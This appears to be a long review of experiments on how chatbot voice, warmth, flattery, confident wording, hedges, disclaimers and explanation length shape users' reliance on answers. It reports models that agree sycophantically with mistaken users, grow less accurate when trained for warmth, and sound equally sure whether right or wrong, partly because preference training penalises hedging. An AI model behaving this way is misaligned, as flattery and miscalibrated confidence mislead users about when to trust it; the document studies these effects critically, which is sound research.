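A designer might reply that a voice or a conversational manner is meant to make a system easier to use. If people understand an answer better, they can better judge whether to accept it, so relying on the system more might be an improvement. This argument is strongest for people who struggle with text, who may get no information at all without a talking chatbot. Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems for new users*, point out that many new internet users know little English and can't get vital information from written sources.

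Studies comparing speech with writing have so far given this reply little support among people who read well. Anderl's listeners found the passages harder to process than readers did and were worse at noticing errors, and people who heard forecasts made riskier decisions than people who read them. But these studies don't show whether a humanlike voice is easier to understand than a mechanical one, or how either affects someone who can't read the text.

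An experiment could separate a humanlike voice's effect on understanding from its social influence. It would deliver the same answers in a humanlike voice and in an equally clear but obviously synthetic one, both with a transcript that participants could reread. Some answers would contain errors that an attentive listener could catch, like the advice about the wolf. Participants would take a short comprehension test and then decide whether to accept each answer. If the humanlike voice helps people understand, they should score higher on the test and reject more of the flawed answers. If it only makes them more trusting, their scores should stay the same and they should accept more of both the correct and the flawed answers. For people who can't use written sources, the experiment would also need a group without the chatbot, to show whether using it leaves them better informed.

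Aribandi and colleagues tested four versions of a voice chatbot that differed in gender, friendliness and personalisation. Users ranked a female, more personalised version first, but when they rated each version separately, their scores depended on whether it had understood their question and answered it accurately.

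## Warm and friendly style

A chatbot without a human name or voice can still seem friendly if it thanks users for their questions, praises them, adds emojis and says how glad it is to help. Psychologists call this quality warmth. According to the stereotype content model in social psychology, people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone intends to help or harm) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions).

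A chatbot that opens every answer with "Great question!" could lead users to accept more of its answers, even though the phrase is no evidence that they are right. Users may assume that a chatbot that speaks kindly also means well, and this good impression may lead them to think it is competent too. When they can't decide between two conflicting answers, they may choose the warmer one. But praise could reduce trust if it makes users suspect that the chatbot is trying to sell them something.

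Warmth is different from agreeing with the user, although flatterers tend to do both. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separate a chatbot's demeanour (how it speaks) from its stance (what it says). If a user says that driverless cars are dangerous, a chatbot can warmly praise the thought and then give a balanced account of the risks and benefits, or it can agree without any warmth.

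A chatbot's agreement can be evidence that a user is right if it agrees more often with correct beliefs than with mistaken ones. If it agrees with 90% of users' correct beliefs and 30% of their mistaken ones, its agreement is three times as likely when the user is right, a likelihood ratio of 3. If its developer makes it more agreeable and it then agrees with 60% of mistaken beliefs, the ratio falls to 1.5. If it agrees with everyone, the ratio is 1 and its agreement is no evidence at all. Unlike praise for the question, agreement also changes the content of the answer, so a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user has given a wrong answer.

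### Greetings in a trivia game

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how a greeting affects reliance on an AI agent. Fifty participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and the opening words of an agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer itself. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. Each participant played with two agents that were identical except that one opened half of its answers with a greeting.

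Greetings made the agent seem 33% warmer and 8% more competent, but they raised reliance by only 1.7%. The most effective greeting, "I'm happy to help!", raised perceived warmth by 49% and reliance by 2.9%. "I'm here to help" had no significant effect on reliance.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. That figure compares groups of users who formed different impressions of the greeting agent. The study didn't randomly assign those impressions, and people may have rated an agent as more competent because they had already relied on it. Perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance and perceived warmth only 7%, which fits the earlier finding that people follow ChatGPT's advice more when they credit it with intelligence than when they credit it with feelings.

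Participants never saw the answers, so they could not tell good ones from bad. The game therefore measured only how willing people were to accept answers, and a greeting appeared to make them very slightly more willing.

### Warmth on right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied both a chatbot's warmth and the correctness of its answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress that hunted in Nepal and northern India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the malaria mosquito.

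The researchers made the warm answers by having the chatbot rewrite the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

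| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Standard error | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.30 | 0.347 |
| Answered correctly, all answers | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
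| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.84 | 0.388 |
| Visited another AI source | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.751 |
| Visited any other website | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.502 |

A coefficient of 0.72 means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. A participant with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing if the warm one gave it. For right answers, a 50% chance would rise to about 66%.

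Yazan and colleagues emphasise the cases where the chatbot was wrong. They suggest that participants were more likely to find conflicting sources in these cases, and that when they were unsure, warmth made them more likely to side with the chatbot without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whom to trust, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

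The idea is reasonable, but the results don't show that warmth affects wrong answers more than right ones. One coefficient is just significant at the 5% level and the other just misses it, yet they differ by only 0.06. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.48. The researchers don't report a test of the interaction between warmth and correctness, which they would need to support the claim. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

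Even that is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the effect on wrong answers runs from an 8% increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold increase. Only one of the eight coefficients in the table is significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for testing right and wrong answers separately. If warmth raised acceptance of both, an analysis of all the answers together should show the effect more clearly, but the p-value in that analysis is 0.077. Each participant used only one chatbot, so extra questions add less information than extra people would.

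Two features of the study could have hidden part of the effect. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one, a modest difference. The statistical models also control for people's trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which participants reported after seeing its answers. If warmth works by raising trust, controlling for trust removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

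Warmth did not detectably reduce accuracy, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Write v for the share of people who, having rejected a wrong answer, then find the right one. When acceptance means choosing the same option as the chatbot, the rule for the change in accuracy becomes

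change = q·ΔR − (1 − q)·ΔW·v

Here the chatbot's accuracy, q, is 0.5. If warmth raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 points and v were 50%, users' accuracy would rise by 2.5 points. So on questions this hard, a cue that adds no evidence can help people even when the chatbot is wrong half the time.

Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people checked answers, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI sources on all six questions, and 63 did so on none.

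### When warmth makes no difference, or backfires

The same team found no sign of extra reliance in a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve that budget. After talking to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, they decided again.

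Every assistant used the same arguments. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. Another variation explained the arguments through analogies from the participant's work or hobbies. The study measured persuasion as the change in participants' confidence in the experts, and reliance as the change in their decision.

The plain, neutral assistant persuaded people most. Adding either warmth or personal analogies alone reduced persuasion. Adding both brought it back up, but not above the plain version. Neither warmth nor personal analogies had a detectable effect on reliance. With all four versions, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

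This finding counts against the idea that friendliness generally makes people follow an AI, but it doesn't directly contradict the trivia result. The assistant argued a case over a whole conversation, and the researchers designed the scenario so that neither side was right, so the study couldn't test whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers. By contrast, the friend-like chatbot for Indian health workers significantly raised acceptance of wrong advice on clear-cut questions, though presenting a chatbot as a friend involves more than adding emojis.

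Together, these experiments suggest that surface warmth has little or no effect on reliance. They don't rule out a moderate effect on factual questions that users find hard to settle.

### Flattery and agreement

Sun and Wang tested praise and agreement separately by having 224 people chat with a language model about driverless cars. The model was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and it either moved towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view.

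Agreeing with users made the model seem more authentic and raised trust when its tone was neutral, but made it seem less authentic and lowered trust when its tone was complimentary. Sun and Wang suggest that people take one friendly signal as sincere but grow suspicious when they get several at once. If so, a model that agrees with users in a neutral tone may mislead them more than one that also compliments them, because nothing makes them suspicious. But the experiment measured trust in a conversation about opinions, so it can't show whether people would accept more errors.

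Other studies also suggest that people like some validation but can have too much. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence did not rise steadily with validation, and in most conditions the heaviest flattery made the AI seem less warm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an ordinary assistant more than one with an objective persona, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Two sycophantic versions also had lower average trust than the ordinary assistant.

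Whether agreement raises trust may depend on whether users can tell that it is false. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), when a model validated participants, they rated its answers about 9% better and had more confidence in both its ability and its integrity. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), by contrast, a model agreed with users on factual questions even when they were wrong. Participants relied on it 58% of the time, and their stated trust in it fell during the task. People can check the answers to factual questions, but they may never find out that a chatbot was wrong to take their side in a personal matter.

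### When warmth comes with worse answers

The experiments with greetings and emojis kept the factual content the same, but giving a chatbot a friendly personality may also change the content. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 31 people consulted two AI advisers built on the same small language model, one told to be extroverted and agreeable and the other to be conscientious and reserved. Participants played an investor with particular preferences, discussed four shares with each adviser, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in them.

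Participants' rankings correlated less with a financial expert's after talks with the extroverted adviser (0.12) than after talks with the conscientious one (0.26). Participants were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.88 on a seven-point scale).

The paper offers only weak evidence that people trust a friendlier adviser more even when its guidance is worse, though it is often cited for this claim. The questionnaire measured emotional trust as feeling content to rely on the adviser. Across all participants, this was almost the same for both advisers (5.15 and 5.04, p = 0.60). It was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood well (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). Trust in the advisers' competence did not differ in either group. Takayanagi and colleagues also give no significance test for the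 difference in the quality of the rankings, which is based on few people and only four shares at a time.

The extroverted adviser emphasized the good points of each investment and left out serious drawbacks, while the other adviser gave a more balanced view. Participants may therefore have liked the good news more than the manner. The cheerfulness also came with missing information, so it was a reason to be more careful.

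A much larger study gives stronger evidence that warmth can come with errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026, first released in 2025) further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on 3,667 answers from real conversations. GPT-4o had first rewritten the answers in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy.

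The researchers then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on one general-knowledge test to 8.6 on medical questions. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap between the versions grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Although warmth is distinct from agreement, training for warmth also made the models agree with users more.

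To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one test. A developer who ran only those tests could therefore miss the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

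All five models were designed in 2024 or earlier. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suspect that the loss of accuracy comes partly from human writing, since people often soften the truth to be kind.

When a warmer version of a model makes more errors, the likelihood ratio for warmth falls below 1. Suppose the original model is wrong 15% of the time, the warm version is wrong 22.4% of the time, and a user is equally likely to meet either. Then 48% of the right answers are warm, but 60% of the wrong ones are. The ratio is about 0.8, so someone who notices the warmth should be slightly less inclined to accept the answer. If warmth makes them more inclined to accept it, they rely on the answer more when they should rely on it less. This reasoning applies to two versions of the same model, because a friendly new model may still be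 far more accurate than a curt old one.

The studies in which warmth didn't change acceptance are less reassuring if warmth can also change the model's error rate. If users accept 60% of wrong answers whatever the tone, they would accept an error in 9% of all cases with the original model (15% × 60%) and in 13.4% with the warm version. If warmth also raised acceptance of wrong answers to 70%, the figure would be 15.7%. In this example, about two thirds of the extra accepted errors come from the model's lower accuracy, and the rest come from users accepting a larger share of wrong answers.

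A chatbot may be able to keep the friendly tone without the errors. Yazan's team kept the facts fixed by writing neutral answers first and then changing only their style. A commercial chatbot could do the same by drafting each answer with the original model and then rewriting it. Its developer would still need to compare the two versions for accuracy, especially when the user is sad or mistaken, because softening a correction could bring the errors back.

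## Confident wording

An AI system can express different levels of confidence in the same answer. If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, it might reply "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The first opening is a certainty marker and the second is a hedge. "It's Nouakchott", which has neither, is a plain statement.

Confident wording is harder to classify than a greeting or a human name because it makes a claim about the answer. "I'm sure" is evidence of accuracy if a system uses it mostly when it is right, but not if the system uses it every time. A user can't tell which is the case from a single answer, because it depends on how the system uses the phrase across many answers.

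### Calibration

A system is linguistically calibrated when the confidence its wording expresses matches how often it is right. Suppose two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but one is calibrated and the other always sounds sure.

| | Calibrated system | Always-sure system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with "I'm sure" | 60, of which 54 are right | 100, of which 70 are right |
| Answers with "I'm not sure, maybe" | 40, of which 16 are right | None |
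| Chance of being right after "I'm sure" | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of being right after the hedge | 40% | n/a |
| Likelihood ratio of "I'm sure" | 3.9 | 1 |

A user who accepts every "I'm sure" and looks up everything else would accept 6 wrong answers from the calibrated system and 30 from the other. Hedging more often would not be enough to fix the second system. If it put "I'm sure" on 60 answers picked at random, about 42 of them, still 70%, would be right.

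Researchers often measure miscalibration by grouping answers according to how confident they sound and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − expressed confidence in the group|

If people read "I'm sure" as 90% and the hedge as 40%, the calibrated system has an error of 0 and the always-sure system has an error of 0.20.

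Wording can have a low calibration error and still not show users which answers to doubt. If a system began all 100 answers with "I'm about 70% sure" and 70 were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but users would learn only how accurate it is overall. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The calibrated system in the table scores 0.79, while the always-sure system scores 0.5, the same as chance.

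### How people read certainty markers, hedges and plain statements

Before testing greetings in a trivia game, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues used a similar game to test confident wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they showed 25 people in the United States 106 questions about national capitals, chosen so that few people would know the answers. Participants saw only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

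They relied on certainty markers 89% of the time and on plain statements 86% of the time. After hedges they relied on Marvin only about 10% of the time and otherwise chose to look the answer up. Results for individual phrases show a gradual decline:

| Opening words | Share who relied on Marvin |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
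| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. But about two thirds of participants still accepted answers worded with "I believe it's". The phrases that led nearly everyone to look the answer up were much blunter, and most combined an admission of ignorance with "maybe". Adding "I believe" to doubtful answers is unlikely to make nearly everyone check them.

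The result for plain statements matters most in practice because chatbots make so many of them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This was reasonable for participants in the experiment because they also saw Marvin hedge, and an agent that sometimes expresses doubt is likely to be surer when it doesn't. People using a chatbot that never hedges can't make that comparison, so the experiment can't show whether they would read its plain statements the same way.

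### Five overconfident answers

Three more groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds with Marvin. This time they saw the full answer and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. As in the greetings game, they gained or lost one point each time they relied on Marvin. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero.

For one group, Marvin was perfectly calibrated, with certainty markers on every right answer and hedges on every wrong one. Participants quickly learned to judge the answers by their wording. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones, and they chose correctly in 97% of all rounds.

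For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty markers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30. Participants chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones. A third group saw the opposite fault, five right answers with hedges, and chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. So the five overconfident answers appear to have lowered participants' accuracy by about 12 percentage points even after Marvin's wording had become reliable.

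The participants' early losses came from a fairly reasonable choice. Only 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right, or roughly ten right and five wrong. Relying on all of them would have earned about five points, compared with zero for relying on none. Participants relied on 73% of the wrong confident answers, but they had no better policy unless they happened to know the capital.

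The later losses probably came mostly from too little reliance on confident answers, which players had learned to doubt because confident wording was unreliable early on. Players in the overconfident game relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, although all of those answers were wrong. If that rate held in the later rounds, and confident and hedged answers were about equally common, players must have looked up nearly a fifth of the confident answers, all of which were right.

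These experiments were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying. This risked also removing sincere players who scored badly because they kept believing Marvin's confident errors, and it made the averages higher than those of everyone who played. Participants also had little reason to be careful, because their scores did not affect their pay.

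### Does models' wording track their accuracy?

In 2023, confident wording in a model's answers was only weakly related to their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, 284 multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, about 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence. When the researchers asked for such markers, the models used certainty markers more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with certainty markers were wrong.

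The wording still carried some information about accuracy, despite this alarming figure. Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the odds of being right were about 2.4 times higher after a certainty marker than after a hedge. Taking "I'm certain" literally would have badly misled a user, but treating it as slightly better than "maybe" would have helped somewhat.

More recent models make fewer errors, but many still don't sound less sure when they are wrong. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how confident various sentences sounded and trained a small model to predict such ratings. They used it to score how confident models' answers sounded on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for many models. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 means that wrong answers sound as confident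 as right ones.

| Model | Ordinary question | Told to hedge when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

On these questions, GPT-5's tone was essentially no guide to whether an answer was right. Its calibration error was 0.47, meaning its expressed confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 47 percentage points. An instruction to hedge reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model evidently contained some information about its own reliability that its usual wording left out. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's wording matched its accuracy more closely when it reasoned more before answering.

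The AUROC scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they partly reflect whether a model declines at the right times. They also depend on an average reader's interpretation of the wording. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" might reasonably mean 30% confidence to one person and 70% to another.

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way, so that its "perhaps" always means 80% confidence. Users could then learn what that model means by each hedge. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted that sentence. Then they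 averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given phrase.

The code was unstable. Within one type of task, GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase differed from its confidence in individual sentences with that phrase by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the averages to a different task, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for similar levels of confidence, so they did little to distinguish higher confidence from lower.

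Models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27. With such a model, users can probably learn more from whether it hedges than from whether it says "perhaps" or "it is likely". The study measured internal confidence, not accuracy. Even if a model's phrases matched its internal confidence perfectly, the wording would not show whether an answer was right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

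Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies, and models differ enough that a new one may not behave like GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a setting closer to ordinary use than the capitals game, which had simple answers and an imaginary agent. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web as they normally would. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose them so that half were right. They excluded 252 of the 656 responses under rules they had set in advance, which left 404 people in four groups.

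One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. A second group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half. The fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
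| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. The changes with impersonal hedges were in the same direction but not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, gives first-person hedges as an example to follow in its design guidance. It also says that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them on their own users.

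The case for "I" over "it" is weaker than it appears in the table. When the researchers compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found a significant difference only in how willing people were to use the system. In the within-group comparisons, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change.

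The hedges in this experiment were also empty, because the researchers placed them at random. It is odd, then, that they helped.

Part of the explanation is that participants could check the answers. They reported using their own web search on 34% of answers with first-person hedges and 23% of answers without. A hedge can therefore prompt people to check an answer even when it gives no information about that answer's accuracy. The effect also seems to have spread beyond the hedged answers. People in the first-person group were right on 73.6% of the unhedged questions and 75.7% of the hedged ones, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on which answers were hedged. Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful with the system as a whole.

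That was a good lesson to draw from a system that was wrong half the time. The hedges were sound evidence about the system as a whole, although they were useless for picking out individual errors. But people with no AI did best, so the hedges only reduced the harm from bad advice.

### Authoritative style and disclaimers

Many chatbots sound confident and carry a small notice that they can make mistakes. Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, tested both features in an online experiment with 594 people. Warning participants beforehand that the agent might give faulty information did not change their trust in it. An authoritative style raised their trust, and people who trusted the agent more afterwards had more favourable attitudes towards the subject of the conversation. These results concern attitudes, so they don't show whether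 people accepted more errors.

Later work has also found little effect from general warnings. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in paragraphs of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and rated how much disclaimers influenced them at 3.25 out of 5. People may overestimate how much disclaimers affect them, but a high average trust rating can't establish this without a comparison between advice with and without disclaimers.

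People often have good reason to ignore a permanent disclaimer, because it appears on both right and wrong answers. An authoritative style used on every answer is no more informative, but people in Metzger's experiment did respond to the style.

### Marking uncertainty word by word

A long answer may be right about most things and wrong about one of them, so a single hedge at the start is a blunt tool. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed signals work better. Their 192 participants, all with degrees, answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. The model's answers were the same in each of four groups, but the display of uncertainty differed:

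- no uncertainty shown
- one score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar
- a score for each step of the argument (the researchers call this relation-level), drawn as a map of linked boxes
- a score for each word (token-level), with less certain words in darker red

Token-level marking raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the other two displays left it about the same. None of the three improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without any display and 64.8% with token-level marking.

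| | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Acceptance gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Steps of the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

When the words were marked, people accepted about six points more of both the right and the wrong answers (another estimate in the same paper is 11 points for wrong answers). So a display meant to expose errors made people more willing to accept answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. The whole-answer score may have been worse, since it shrank the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost ten points, but the differences in this gap between displays were not statistically significant.

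The red shading probably failed partly because it measures how predictable a word is. A model may give similar probabilities to "often" and "usually", where the choice hardly matters, and a high probability to a false dose. When only a few words are red, the answer may also look as if someone has checked the rest.

The map of the argument also led people to check the answer less. They clicked on its links in 32% of trials, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the map was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help, but their accuracy was no higher. This detailed display of uncertainty had the opposite effect to the vague hedge in Kim's experiment, which led people to consult other sources.

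The experiment can't isolate the level of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores. The team did this deliberately, on the grounds that each level needs its own method in real products. A plainer map or a different way of scoring words might give other results. (The paper also cites Metzger's experiment as showing that disclaimers reduce overtrust, but the disclaimer had no effect on trust.)

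### How training can favour confident answers

A language model can develop a confident style during training, even if its developer didn't intend it. The model first learns to predict text. Developers then often train it on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers dislike hedging, the language model learns to avoid it.

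Zhou and colleagues found that, among older GPT and Llama 2 models, those without preference training used more hedges than certainty markers, while those with it used more certainty markers than hedges. They also tested an open reward model on the openings of answers about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for certainty markers and −1.86 for hedges.

In the human choices behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So people preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty, and the capitals game suggests that users rely on plain statements almost as much as on "I'm sure".

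The differences in the human choices are small, and a preference for correct answers could explain them, because models' hedged answers are wrong more often. But a reward model trained on those choices may learn to penalise the hedge itself, even when it reflects real uncertainty. The test with capital cities supports this, because the low scores went to opening phrases rather than to wrong answers.

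Training can also make a model's confident wording more informative. Tao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each of 200 questions ten times and measured how much its answers agreed. They then trained it on sentences whose confidence matched that agreement. On one set of general questions, its AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 to 0.73 without any instruction to hedge. On the harder SimpleQA questions, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and calibration error barely changed. The approach is promising, but it bases the model's confidence on consistency, so the model can still sound confident when it is consistently wrong.

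### Does hedging just make people underrely?

Developers have reason to worry about using too many hedges. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), a paper on conversational navigation, recommends hedging but warns that constant expressions of uncertainty may erode trust in reliable outputs. In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). If hedges only make users more likely to reject any answer, users will accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

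In Kim and colleagues' study, a first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and of wrong answers by 8.4 points (from 56.4% to 48.0%). An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance by 11.7 and 15.2 points, respectively. Both kinds of hedge therefore reduced overreliance more than they caused underreliance, although this analysis was exploratory.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and the earlier rule for two-option questions, q·ΔR − (1 − q)·ΔW, predicts a gain of 2.7 points on answers with a first-person hedge. If people responded the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, the rule would predict a loss of 1.9 points from a randomly placed first-person hedge and about 9 points from an impersonal one. The first-person hedge breaks even when the system is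 right 74% of the time, and the impersonal one at 57%. The objection is therefore correct about indiscriminate hedging on a good system.

The case against hedging is much weaker when hedges track errors. Suppose the 90% system hedged on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, or 15 answers in every 100. If users responded as they did to first-person hedges, their accuracy over all its answers would rise by about 0.2 percentage points instead of falling. This small gain assumes that users react to an informative hedge exactly as they did to a random one. But in the capitals game with a calibrated Marvin, people learned within 20 rounds to follow nearly every confident answer and almost no hedged ones, even if they had first met five needless hedges.

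## Longer answers, empty explanations, citations and signs of effort

Chatbots usually add a few sentences of explanation to an answer, often some links, and sometimes a record of the reasoning that came first. Any of these can contain a good reason to believe the answer, but checking whether they do takes work, while a user can see at a glance that an answer is long or has links. Chatbots can also produce long explanations and links for wrong answers.

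### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations independently of whether the answers were right. In this part of their research, 179 people estimated the chance that a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o) had correctly answered a question from an exam or trivia quiz. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

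Participants were more confident that an answer was right when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The data favoured no difference between these two conditions by about four to one.

Most of these participants were not experts. When they overruled a model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who knows physics might learn a lot more from 115 words about colliding carts than from nine, but for a reader who can't judge the content, the extra words seem to add only confidence.

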